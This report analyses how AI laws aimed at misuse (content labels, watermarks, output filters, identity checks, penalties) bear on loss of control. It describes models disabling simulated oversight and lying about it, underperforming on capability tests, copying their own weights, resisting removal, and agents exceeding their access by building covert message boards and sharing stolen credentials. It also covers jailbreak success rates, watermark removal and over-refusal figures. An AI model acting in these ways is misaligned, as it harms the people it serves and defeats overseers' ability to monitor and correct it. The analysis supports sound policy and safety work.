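# AI laws aimed at misuse and what they do about loss of control

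## Misuse, loss of control and the points where a law can act

Many artificial intelligence (AI) laws concern people who use AI to do harm, such as someone who makes a sexual deepfake (a synthetic image of a real person) or fakes a politician's speech before an election. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for policymakers, that American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Nearly all states now prohibit sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent, and more than half ban deceptive AI-generated campaign material or require a disclaimer on it.

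Five remedies recur in AI laws aimed at misuse. A content label is a visible notice, metadata record or hidden watermark showing that AI made a piece of content. An output filter is software that checks requests to a model, or the model's answers, and blocks those in prohibited categories. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a seller to verify a customer's identity before selling computing power, model access or another sensitive service. A use-based penalty is a civil or criminal sanction for what a person did with an AI system. Deepfake crimes are one type of use-based penalty, but they are common enough to count as a fifth remedy. All five are specific to misuse because they depend on a human wrongdoer or on recognisably harmful content.

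It is less clear what the five laws would do about an AI system that acts against its developer's intentions without a malicious user. One view is that they would do nothing. Checking this requires tracing how each kind of harm comes about, step by step.

### Three terms

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. For example, someone asks an image generator for a pornographic picture of a colleague, the generator produces what they asked for, and they post it.

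Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, and the error stayed hidden until conditions changed. Misalignment can also start with a goal that only approximates the intended one. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making their answers more accurate.

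Bengio and colleagues define loss of control, the extreme case, as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. This remains hypothetical. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, discuss a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux in which an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure. Work at hospitals and ports slows severely. People take the affected systems offline while the AI system resists removal, and recovery is slow.

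Not every definition sets the bar so high. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI speaks of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and on a literal reading that has already happened. Stix and colleagues cite a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They sort cases by severity (how many people a case affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), which gives three degrees:

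- *Deviation* does some harm and is easy to contain. The database and the purchase belong here.
- *Bounded loss of control* does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty, possibly at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

Stix and colleagues put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from the point at which the US Department of Homeland Security counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. They reviewed 130 works and found only 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to put a dollar figure on, eight bounded and four strict. The dollar figures are less exact than they look, because the same cost estimate is used for both severity and persistence. The ordering is still useful because a law might address deviation but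 not the more serious degrees.

Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control, and the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* also excludes them. A less serious, recoverable case is better called a loss-of-control incident. Examples include the deleted database and, on a larger scale, the intrusion of OpenAI's agents into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

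A broader definition of loss of control would change this analysis. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that people are in control when they can set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, so they can lose control through AI disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. They add that this has long been possible. Their definition may well better capture what people care about. The narrower definition is more useful for judging a statute, because it identifies a particular system, run by a particular company, that a rule can apply to.

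### How misuse unfolds

*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a post by Anderljung and Hazell for the research organisation GovAI, describes a "Misuse Chain" with three stages: a malicious actor gains a capability, the actor's use of it causes harm, and the actor then faces consequences while the victim receives redress. Dividing the chain into more stages shows where each of the five remedies applies.

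| Step | In the case of a sexual deepfake | Remedy that acts there |
|---|---|---|
| A person gains access | Opens an account with an image generator | Customer identity check |
| The person asks | Types the request | Output filter on requests |
| The person receives an output | Gets the picture | Output filter on answers; content label |
| The person causes harm | Posts the picture | Content label, if a platform or viewer checks for it |
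| The person faces punishment | Stands trial or pays damages | Use-based penalty; deepfake crime |

Penalties can also prevent misuse before it starts, since a person who expects punishment may never type the request. This deterrence works only if the person knows about the penalty and wants to avoid it.

Anderljung and Hazell prefer that legislatures act late in the chain where that is enough, because early restrictions are blunt. For example, a filter that blocks all text about violence also blocks work on novels that contain violence. They accept restrictions on access and capability when the potential harm is grave, when later measures are too weak, or when the restriction can prevent misuse without blocking much legitimate use. This seems sound advice about misuse, but it draws law towards users and their outputs and away from the developer, where loss of control would begin.

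### How control could slip away

That second chain starts with training. Developers cannot fully predict what behaviour training will produce, and the coin-seeking agent shows how an unintended aim can go unnoticed while performance looks good.

The next point is internal use, in which a developer runs its own model for training, testing or research without releasing it to customers. The danger depends on the setting. Bengio and colleagues single out the systems a model interacts with, the channels through which it can affect the world, and the actions it is authorised to take. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks, including the chance to copy itself.

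Then the system takes an action nobody intended. In laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues describe, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, produced false statements about what they had done.

The last step is for the model to spread beyond the developer's systems. In at least one laboratory study, researchers presented a model with code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as its own, and the model copied them to new servers. Outside the laboratory, a copy needs computers to run on. Bengio and colleagues reported that, as of February 2026, models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computing.

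Loss of control can happen before or after a model is released, and it doesn't require anyone to open an account or type a harmful request. It leaves no offender to punish, except perhaps a careless developer. The steps leading to it overlap with those leading to misuse at one point, where a system that has left its developer's servers must obtain computing power from someone, as a customer would.

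Misuse and loss of control can also overlap. A person might design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI systems should be free of it. Bengio and colleagues say it is highly uncertain how common such motives are. In that case there is a wrongdoer to prosecute, though punishing that person would not by itself bring the system back under control.

### Four questions to ask of any rule

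If misuse and loss of control cause harm through different sequences of events, we should judge a rule by which steps it can affect. Answering four questions is mostly enough to identify those steps.

1. *Whom does it bind?* Curl and Rozenshtein list seven kinds of actor, from chip makers and cloud providers through model developers to end users. A duty on end users does not touch a developer's own experiments.
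2. *When does it start to apply?* A rule that begins when a product reaches the public leaves out training and internal use, the first two steps towards loss of control.
3. *What does it observe?* A rule may look at content, at a customer's identity, or at what a system does. Deleting a database leaves no offensive picture for a filter to catch.
4. *Does it need a human wrongdoer, or the system's cooperation, to work?* Deterrence needs the first. A safeguard that the system could switch off needs the second.

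Broad mechanisms are rules on developers that apply whether the danger comes from a user or from the system itself. In a third-party evaluation, or audit, outside experts test a model or inspect the developer's safety practices. Incident reporting requires a developer to tell the authorities when something has gone seriously wrong. A safety framework sets out in advance how a developer will manage risks as its models grow more capable. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given setting. Liability makes a developer pay for harm its system causes. Limits on access and permissions restrict a system to what its task requires.

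None of these automatically passes the four questions. Like a labelling rule, an audit duty that starts at public release does not cover the period before release. The fourth question is especially awkward for evaluation, because a test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests when they had information that high scores would restrict their deployment.

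### How good the evidence is

A legislator might reasonably ask whether loss of control deserves a law. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to grade the evidence. It covers 19 studies and eight properties that theorists regard as necessary for loss of control: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation (the coin agent's failure), persuasion, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed reward), self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. Three raters independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. A majority vote decided each score.

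Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible". Replication was rated "speculative" because the two studies of it disagreed, and situational awareness was rated "weakly implausible". Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, four of them weakly plausible. No study received the top score for how well its findings hold outside the experiment. Most of the deception studies, for instance, used prompts that pushed the model towards deceiving, so it is unclear whether it would deceive without them.

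The summary verdict on loss of control is also "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability estimate. Uuk and colleagues decline to combine the eight results into one estimate because nobody has a validated model of how the properties add up. The grades also depend on how strict the raters are. Under harsher scoring, only strategic deception stays at "weakly plausible", while under more lenient scoring, strategic deception and agency both rise to "highly plausible".

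The result for situational awareness deserves some suspicion. Bengio and colleagues say that models now regularly recognise evaluation prompts as tests. Uuk and colleagues discount such findings because a model may have memorised public test questions. That is a fair objection to the claim that a model knows what it is, but it matters less to a regulator, who has a problem whenever models can tell tests from ordinary use, however they do it.

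The larger weakness of the studies is their age. They cover systems available up to mid-2025, so they all predate the Hugging Face intrusion. Bengio and colleagues' judgement that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, made in February 2026, also predates it. Better studies may not close the gap in the evidence, because nobody can responsibly test whether a model would succeed in escaping into the real world. Uuk and colleagues conclude that regulators should not hold structurally different risks to the same standard of proof. Under a single standard, misuse would nearly always come first because it leaves victims and court records.

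### Two risks that can pull against each other

This is one of their reasons for analysing misuse and loss of control separately. The other is that misuse comes from outside the system and loss of control from within it, so the two need different measures, even though a system out of control could itself carry out a cyberattack or help to make a weapon. Persuasion and autonomous replication still matter to both risks, so money spent on testing for them serves both.

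A stronger reason to keep misuse and loss of control apart is that work on one can worsen the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) makes this argument about artificial general intelligence, meaning hypothetical AI superior to humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such a system may seize power if it is misaligned, because power helps with almost any goal. Aligning it makes it do what somebody wants, and that person may be a criminal or a dictator.

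They think the dilemma comes from existing alignment techniques, not from the meaning of the word "alignment". A system aligned with the interests of everyone whose interests count morally would wrong nobody, and partial alignment might prevent a takeover without making large-scale misuse easy. But developers commonly tune a model on human ratings of its answers, which makes it more helpful and more obedient to instructions, and those qualities are as useful to a poisoner as to a chemist. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but users keep finding prompts that get around it, and a little further tuning can remove it. If a model's makers can readily correct it, someone else can also redirect it. They acknowledge that the argument is speculative, and it covers only a few techniques.

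Some policies do trade the risk of misuse against the risk of loss of control. More public money for alignment research might do so, as might a decision on whether developers may publish the weights of powerful models. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect many rules to lower both risks or at least raise neither. They name mandatory third-party risk assessment, clearer liability, compulsory reporting of safety cases and know-your-customer requirements. The first three are broad mechanisms, but the fourth is one of the five misuse remedies, and its inclusion is evidence against the view that such remedies do nothing about loss of control. Their support for the list is thin, though. They argue that a measure's success against one risk gives no clear reason to expect it to increase the other, which doesn't show that it reduces both. Identity checks, at least, could plausibly reduce the risk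 of loss of control too, because models have had trouble passing them to rent computing power.

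## Content labels and watermarks

Content labels look less promising than identity checks as a defence against loss of control, because they mark a picture, recording or text without changing the system that made it. The three main kinds are visible notices, signed metadata and statistical watermarks.

### How each kind works

A visible notice is a caption, icon or spoken announcement that AI made the content. China's national standard allows the letters "AI" in text or superscript, or a voice or rhythm in audio, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). Viewers can read such a notice without special software, but anyone can crop it out.

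Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. The main standard for signing it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. An image generator that follows the standard writes a short record of what made each picture and when. It adds a hash, a string of characters computed from the picture that changes if anyone alters it, and signs the record with a cryptographic key that only the generator's operator holds. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature, and a mismatch shows that someone has changed the picture or the record.

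Deleting the record is much easier than forging it. Taking a screenshot, for example, creates a new file without the record. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that C2PA makes tampering evident but cannot prevent someone from removing the metadata. The standard partly addresses this by keeping a copy of the record elsewhere, which can be found again through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the image.

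A statistical watermark hides the label in the content itself. In images and sound, software nudges pixels or frequencies into a pattern that a detector can find. For text, the best-known method comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one token (a word or word piece) at a time, after scoring every token in its vocabulary for how well it would fit next. Before each choice, the watermarking software does two things:

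1. It uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary, seemingly at random, into a green list and a red list.
2. It adds a small bonus to the scores of the green tokens.

The model then chooses as usual. Readers rarely notice, since most sentences can continue in several good ways. A detector with the key can rebuild the green list for each position and count the green tokens, without access to the model. It then calculates

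z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

T is the number of tokens tested, and G is the number of them on the green list. γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary that goes on the green list each time, so it is also the chance that a token written without the watermark is green. Unmarked text should therefore contain about γT green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from γT, and z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds γT.

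Suppose a text has 200 tokens, γ is 0.5 and 140 tokens are green. About 100 would be green by chance. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = √50, or about 7.07, so z = 40 / 7.07, or about 5.7. Unmarked text would score that high roughly once in a hundred million times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which this text exceeds.

The same calculation shows why short excerpts and edited text are harder to detect. If someone copies only 50 tokens and 35 of them are green, the green share is still 70%, but z drops to about 2.8. If an editor replaces half the tokens in a 200-token text with ordinary text, we should expect about 120 green tokens, and z is again about 2.8. With 800 tokens at that same 60% share, z returns to 5.7. The method also needs text whose wording can vary. There is hardly any other way to write a standard command for copying a file, so the bonus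 can change almost nothing.

### Who has to label what

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, which develop and market AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in machine-readable form. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, with special treatment for satire, fiction and text under human editorial control. Both duties began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* points out that they apply to AI systems and not to the models inside them, so a firm that builds a product on another company's model has duties too.

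Under an amendment that the Council of the European Union (2026) adopted in July, providers of systems on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A ban on AI systems for making intimate deepfakes also starts on 2 December.

Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission and the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, have accepted as adequate. The code expects at least two layers of marking for most content because no single technique is good enough (DLA Piper, 2026). According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, these layers are signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. IPTC thinks only C2PA currently qualifies for the metadata layer. Logging outputs in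 a registry, or storing fingerprints of them, is optional.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), or SB 942, also took effect on 2 August 2026, after lawmakers postponed it from January. It requires providers to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for checking it. The disclosure gives the provider, the system, the time of creation and a unique identifier. At first the act covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. An amending law, SB 1000, removed that threshold on 30 September 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026), so the act now covers almost any generative system open to the Californian public. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology are exempt until 2029.

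From 1 January 2027, California will also require large online platforms to look for provenance data (records of where content came from) and show users what they find, and will bar them from knowingly removing it. From 2028, makers of cameras and recorders must mark authentic recordings. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Congress may cut back some of these duties. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House draft that would override parts of SB 942.

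China acted earlier and more broadly. Four agencies issued its labelling measures in March 2025, effective 1 September 2025, and they cover text and virtual scenes as well as images, audio and video (Technology's Legal Edge, *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content*, 2025). Generation services must add both visible and hidden labels, and the platforms that distribute the content also have duties. Users must declare AI-generated content when they publish it. Nobody may maliciously delete, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *China further regulates AI-generated content*, 2025).

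### How often labels appear, and how long they last

Before these duties began in Europe and California, labelling was patchy. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38%.

Platforms then lose many of the labels that generators do apply. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, which it put in the video's description. An audit the same year by Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found correct labels on only about 30% of 516 AI-generated posts across several large platforms. These results are a baseline for the new laws and can't be used to judge whether the laws are working. California's rule against stripping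 provenance data addresses this failure but hasn't taken effect yet.

Text watermarks hold up better than the calculations above might suggest, provided there is plenty of text. In a follow-up study, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people thoroughly paraphrase watermarked passages. The detector still found the watermark, but needed about 800 tokens on average when set to wrongly flag one unmarked text in 100,000. It can therefore help with checking an essay, but is not much help with a short message.

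Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 942 and SB 1000, concedes that some marking methods cannot yet withstand file compression, added noise or conversion to another format. His statement appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). He also worries that visible labels lead people to treat everything unlabelled as authentic, so the bill, as it stood in June, dropped the duty to offer users a visible label. His worry seems justified while most AI-generated posts carry no label.

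### What labels do about loss of control

Even a perfect label would only inform an audience. Becker's own office modestly describes the act as a tool that helps voters and journalists check where content came from, and acknowledges in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) that transparency alone cannot prevent fraud. Judged by the four questions, labeling is far from restraining a system.

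Labelling laws mainly apply to companies that offer generative systems to the public, and to the platforms and organisations that spread the output. They cover developers as suppliers of a service. California's act covers only publicly accessible systems, so it doesn't apply to models that are still in training or used only internally.

The EU's AI Act covers systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service (scope clause in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act defines putting into service to include a company's own use, so a developer whose staff rely on an in-house writing or coding agent may have to mark the text it produces. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system is placed on the market or put into service, which is when an unintended aim would first form.

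The limited scope of labels is a bigger problem than their timing. An agent that copies its weights to another server, deletes a database or widens its own permissions does so by running commands, which produce no content for an audience to see labelled. Even if a regulator counted the commands as synthetic text, the computer receiving them would carry them out whether or not they were marked.

Labels do better on the fourth question, because they don't depend on a human wrongdoer. A generator that complies with the law marks every picture, whatever the purpose of the request. The existing statutes therefore already apply in a small number of loss-of-control cases. Suppose an AI system acting on its own tries to get a password from an employee by ordering a recording in a manager's cloned voice from a commercial service. The service has to mark the recording just as it would for a human fraudster,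 and a suspicious employee could check for the mark. Uuk and colleagues count persuasion among the properties necessary for loss of control, so this overlap deserves some weight. The mark doesn't help if the system uses a model that doesn't mark its output, or if the employee believes the recording without checking it.

Part of the fourth question is whether a safeguard needs the system's cooperation. A label usually doesn't, because software around the model attaches the metadata and applies the watermark. But a system that gains control of that software can switch both off.

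### Could a mark trace a system acting without authority?

The best case for a larger overlap is that watermarks could help investigators after an incident. If a company finds unexplained messages, notes and scripts on its servers, it urgently needs to know whose AI system wrote them, because the operator may be able to shut the system down. A watermark in the text could show whose system it was, and the technique already works outside the laboratory. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) of Google DeepMind tested a text watermark on nearly 20 million responses from the Gemini chatbot and found no significant drop in users' ratings.

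Using such marks to trace a rogue system would take more than the present laws require:

- Developers would have to watermark everything their models write, including in internal use.
- The mark would have to identify the developer, and preferably the session, with logs to match it against.
- Investigators would need quick access to every developer's detector, or to a shared one.
- The system would have to leave behind enough text, and varied enough text, for the test to work.

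The mark would also have to survive when the model is copied, which is the hardest condition. The green-list bonus is in the software that runs a model, not in its weights. If a model copies its weights elsewhere and runs under ordinary software, its text carries no mark, so tracing fails in the most serious case. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that models can be trained to produce watermarked text without the extra software, which puts the mark into the weights, but further training on ordinary text removed it. Watermarks look more useful for tracing an agent that still runs on its developer's machines but accesses other people's.

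None of the three labelling laws was written to help investigators trace content to a particular AI agent. California requires a hidden disclosure with a unique identifier, but not for text. The EU covers text, and signatories to its code must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, which would help an investigator. But a provider can comply with a mark that shows only that AI generated the content, and the code makes the registry of outputs optional. China's hidden labels for text are in the file's metadata, so they aren't carried over when an agent types the same words into another program. Lawmakers had good reason not to require more identification, since a label that traced every picture to a particular person would expose millions of ordinary users.

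Identifiers for AI agents fit the problem better because they attach to the agent that is acting. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session. The ID would link to information that other parties need, including whom to contact if the system malfunctions. An agent might present its ID, cryptographically signed to prevent forgery, when it requests something from a website or cloud provider. If the agent misbehaved, the website could report the ID, and the company running the agent could find the session and stop it.

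Agent IDs work only if someone issues them, the companies running agents keep logs, and the services that agents contact check the IDs. Those services would also have to refuse or restrict agents that show no ID, since a system evading control is unlikely to show one. To do that, they would have to tell unidentified agents from human visitors, which is hard when agents use ordinary web browsers. A stolen ID would also defeat the check.

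The labelling laws don't require any of this because they protect people who see, hear or read something. Article 50 obliges companies to tell users when they are dealing with a chatbot, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) notes, but they owe that duty to people, not to a web server that receives an agent's request. A law on agent identifiers would have to bind the companies that run agents and the services those agents contact, and cover requests between machines that no member of the public sees.

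## Output filters

An output filter can stop an answer before anyone receives it, so it acts earlier than a label. It uses a classifier, a program trained on examples to estimate how likely a text is to belong to a category, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. The classifier may score the request, the model's answer or both together.

### How a filter decides

The operator sets a threshold for the score, and exchanges that score below it pass. When an exchange scores above it, the software blocks it, logs it for staff to review, or hands the request to a weaker model. Anthropic uses this last option for its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models. Classifiers check every user request, and an older model may answer the ones they flag.

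Scoring the question and answer together works better than scoring them separately, since an answer may look harmless until it is read with the question. When Anthropic switched to a classifier that reads both, successful attacks by human testers fell by more than half, but computing costs rose by 50%. Developers therefore filter in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast first classifier that checks only whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model trained to reason about safety rules sorts the answer into a risk category and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the activations of the model writing the answer, which are the numbers it computes internally as it writes. If these suggest that the answer will be harmful, the system holds back the text while a separate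 check decides whether to release it.

A lower threshold means fewer missed harms and more false alarms. Because dangerous requests are rare, even a tiny error rate on harmless requests can make most blocks false alarms. Suppose 100 requests in a million are dangerous and a filter blocks 95 of them. If it also blocks 0.38% of the harmless requests, that is about 3,800 false alarms, and only one blocked request in 41 is dangerous. At an error rate of 0.05%, there are about 500 false alarms, and roughly one blocked request in six is dangerous.

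### What the published figures show

I made up the number of dangerous requests in that example, but the two error rates are Anthropic's. Its paper *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares two versions of the company's filter. Anthropic trains the filter on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what the model may and may not help with.

| | First version | Second version |
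|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 4.4%, against 86% with no filter | No comparable rate; one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The claim that the first filter blocked 95% of attacks is based on the fall from 86% to 4.4%. These attacks were deliberate attempts to get past the model's safety training, so the figure does not describe ordinary traffic. The second version's result comes from more than 1,700 hours of human testing. The effectiveness figures for the two versions measure different things, so they should not be used to calculate an improvement. The reductions in cost and wrongful refusals are easier to interpret. They matter for policy because, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind the newer system, acknowledges, both problems had made the first version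 hard to deploy.

Outside testers have found lower rates. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards enabled, using biology requests that included some it thought the model should refuse. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra refused 82.9% of those, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, roughly halving the share it missed. It also answered fewer of the benign requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. SecureBio counted evasive answers as refusals and tested the model and its filters together, so these results do not isolate the filters' effect. They also cannot be compared with Anthropic's 0.05%, which covers a month of general traffic, most of it presumably unrelated to biology.

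Anthropic has accepted more false alarms for its stronger models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's cyber classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably benign so that they miss fewer harmful ones. Before the US government lifted export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases. This classifier also increased the number of requests wrongly flagged during routine coding and debugging.

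An output filter can have little effect on a model's average score and still be a serious nuisance to users in some fields, such as chemists. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports tests of Fable 5 by the evaluation firm Vals AI. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93% when an older model answered whatever Fable 5 refused, and about 56% when refusals counted as failures. Its overall score across all subjects changed only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

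The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides the most useful independent evidence on how well output filters work. In December 2025, it reported finding universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But for requests about biological misuse, finding one took 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier. A filter of this kind makes an attack take more time and effort but doesn't guarantee that it will fail.

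How much protection output filters provide depends on the developer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. This is a decent argument for a legal minimum. If some companies already run effective filters and others don't, a law could require the others to match them, leaving attackers fewer weak models to choose from.

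### Filters are often off where control could slip

All these figures are for customer traffic or tests that imitate it. Developers often switch filters off for their own work. They have good reason to do so in capability tests, which measure what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. A filter that blocked the answers would make a dangerous model look safe.

OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 Hugging Face incident confirms that the cyber evaluations involved ran without the classifiers the company uses for customers, and adds that training and evaluation workloads often lack them. Outside testers also run evaluations without them. In a post on third-party evaluations, OpenAI (2026) says that AISI disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers for an evaluation that began on 25 July, during which the model twice acted outside the boundary AISI had intended.

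Take a filter that stops 95% of dangerous answers to customers and runs on no internal work. It cuts the first risk by 95% and the second by nothing. The effect on the total depends on how the risk divides:

total reduction = c × e

Here c is the share of the risk that arises in customer traffic, and e is the filter's effectiveness there. If half the risk arises in customer traffic and the filter stops 95% of it, the total risk falls by 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%. A perfect filter would reduce it by 50%. Nobody has a good estimate of c, and it surely differs between harms. It should be close to 1 for weapons advice to amateurs, who depend on models that others have built. It could be much lower for loss of control, because a model is trained and used internally before customers have access to it.

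Filtering duties may cover the most capable models least. An internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the activity in July. A filtering duty that began at release would not have applied to it.

### Prohibited subjects and ordinary-looking work

Switching the same filters on everywhere would close only part of the gap. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* lists what the model's checks block: offensive cybersecurity techniques, biology and life sciences, and attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking. A misaligned action need not involve any of these. For example, the command to delete a database has the same wording whether an engineer requested it or forbade it. The deletion is harmful when the agent lacks permission, and a classifier cannot determine that from the command alone. It would also need the agent's instructions and information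 about what the agent was allowed to access.

OpenAI's incident report gives an example from two months before the breach. On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note in a shared software store reading "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the store served as a message board. They built it using a login OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any vulnerability. In July, agents built another board in the same software and used it to share exposed credentials for Hugging Face accounts.

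No sensible list of prohibited subjects would include asking for a file. A filter strict enough to block the May note would also block a lot of office work.

### The argument that both risks need the same monitoring

Richard Ngo thinks it is a mistake to separate misuse from loss of control. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, he argues that the distinction made sense while AI systems were tools. Once they are agents, he says, misusing one mostly means telling it to do something by itself. What happens next is much the same as if the system had started on its own.

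If that is right, much of the defensive work is the same work. Ngo gives several pairs:

- Monitoring users for signs of misuse takes much the same infrastructure as monitoring AI systems for signs of misalignment.
- A saboteur may plant a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, while a deceptive model may change its behaviour when some condition is met. Finding either means searching for the inputs that cause a radical change.
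- A person may give a model an input that makes it misbehave, and so may another AI system.

One proposal is that policymakers think in terms of "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems trying to seize power illegitimately. On this view, we usually don't need to know whether the people or the AI systems are in charge of a coalition.

OpenAI's misuse filter for Astra and the monitoring it now uses inside the company both start with classifiers that read the model's activations, and both escalate suspicious cases to a more powerful system. A company that has built either one therefore has many of the parts for the other.

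OpenAI's findings about the July incident seem to strengthen the case. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the filters on its customer products would have flagged the high-risk outputs in the evaluation as unsafe. A feature called auto-review, in which a second model checks any command that needs extra permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI also says the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since deployed, which reads a model's written reasoning alongside its actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI goes further in *Path to Astra* (2026), saying it believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident.

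The company produced these findings itself, about safeguards it sells or has just adopted, and it already knew how the incident had turned out. Running a filter over old records can show that the filter would have raised a flag. It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened next, because agents that kept trying other routes when blocked in July might have done so again.

The finding about customer filters is also less relevant to misalignment than it first appears. The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, which is work that OpenAI restricts for customers. A cyber filter would presumably have flagged agents that stayed inside the test as well as those that left it. In blocking mode it would have spoiled the test, and in logging mode it might have produced so many alerts about authorised hacking that nobody noticed the unauthorised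 hacking.

Misuse filters can still detect misalignment when the system's unauthorised behaviour involves a prohibited subject, as some of the worst routes to loss of control probably do. On 8 May, four days before the note about the protein file, an agent working on a spreadsheet tried to trick a server into fetching material from the internet for it, though nobody had asked it to hack anything. A cyber filter on that training run might well have caught the attempt, since hacking looks much the same whoever starts it, but it would have found nothing to flag in the note.

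Chain-of-thought monitoring is better suited to loss of control than output filters are, because OpenAI designed it to look for unauthorised access, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. But it is a separate system, and a law requiring filters for prohibited content would not require it. Astra uses both systems, and its misalignment monitor runs alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation, though OpenAI warns that harm may occur before the monitor intervenes.

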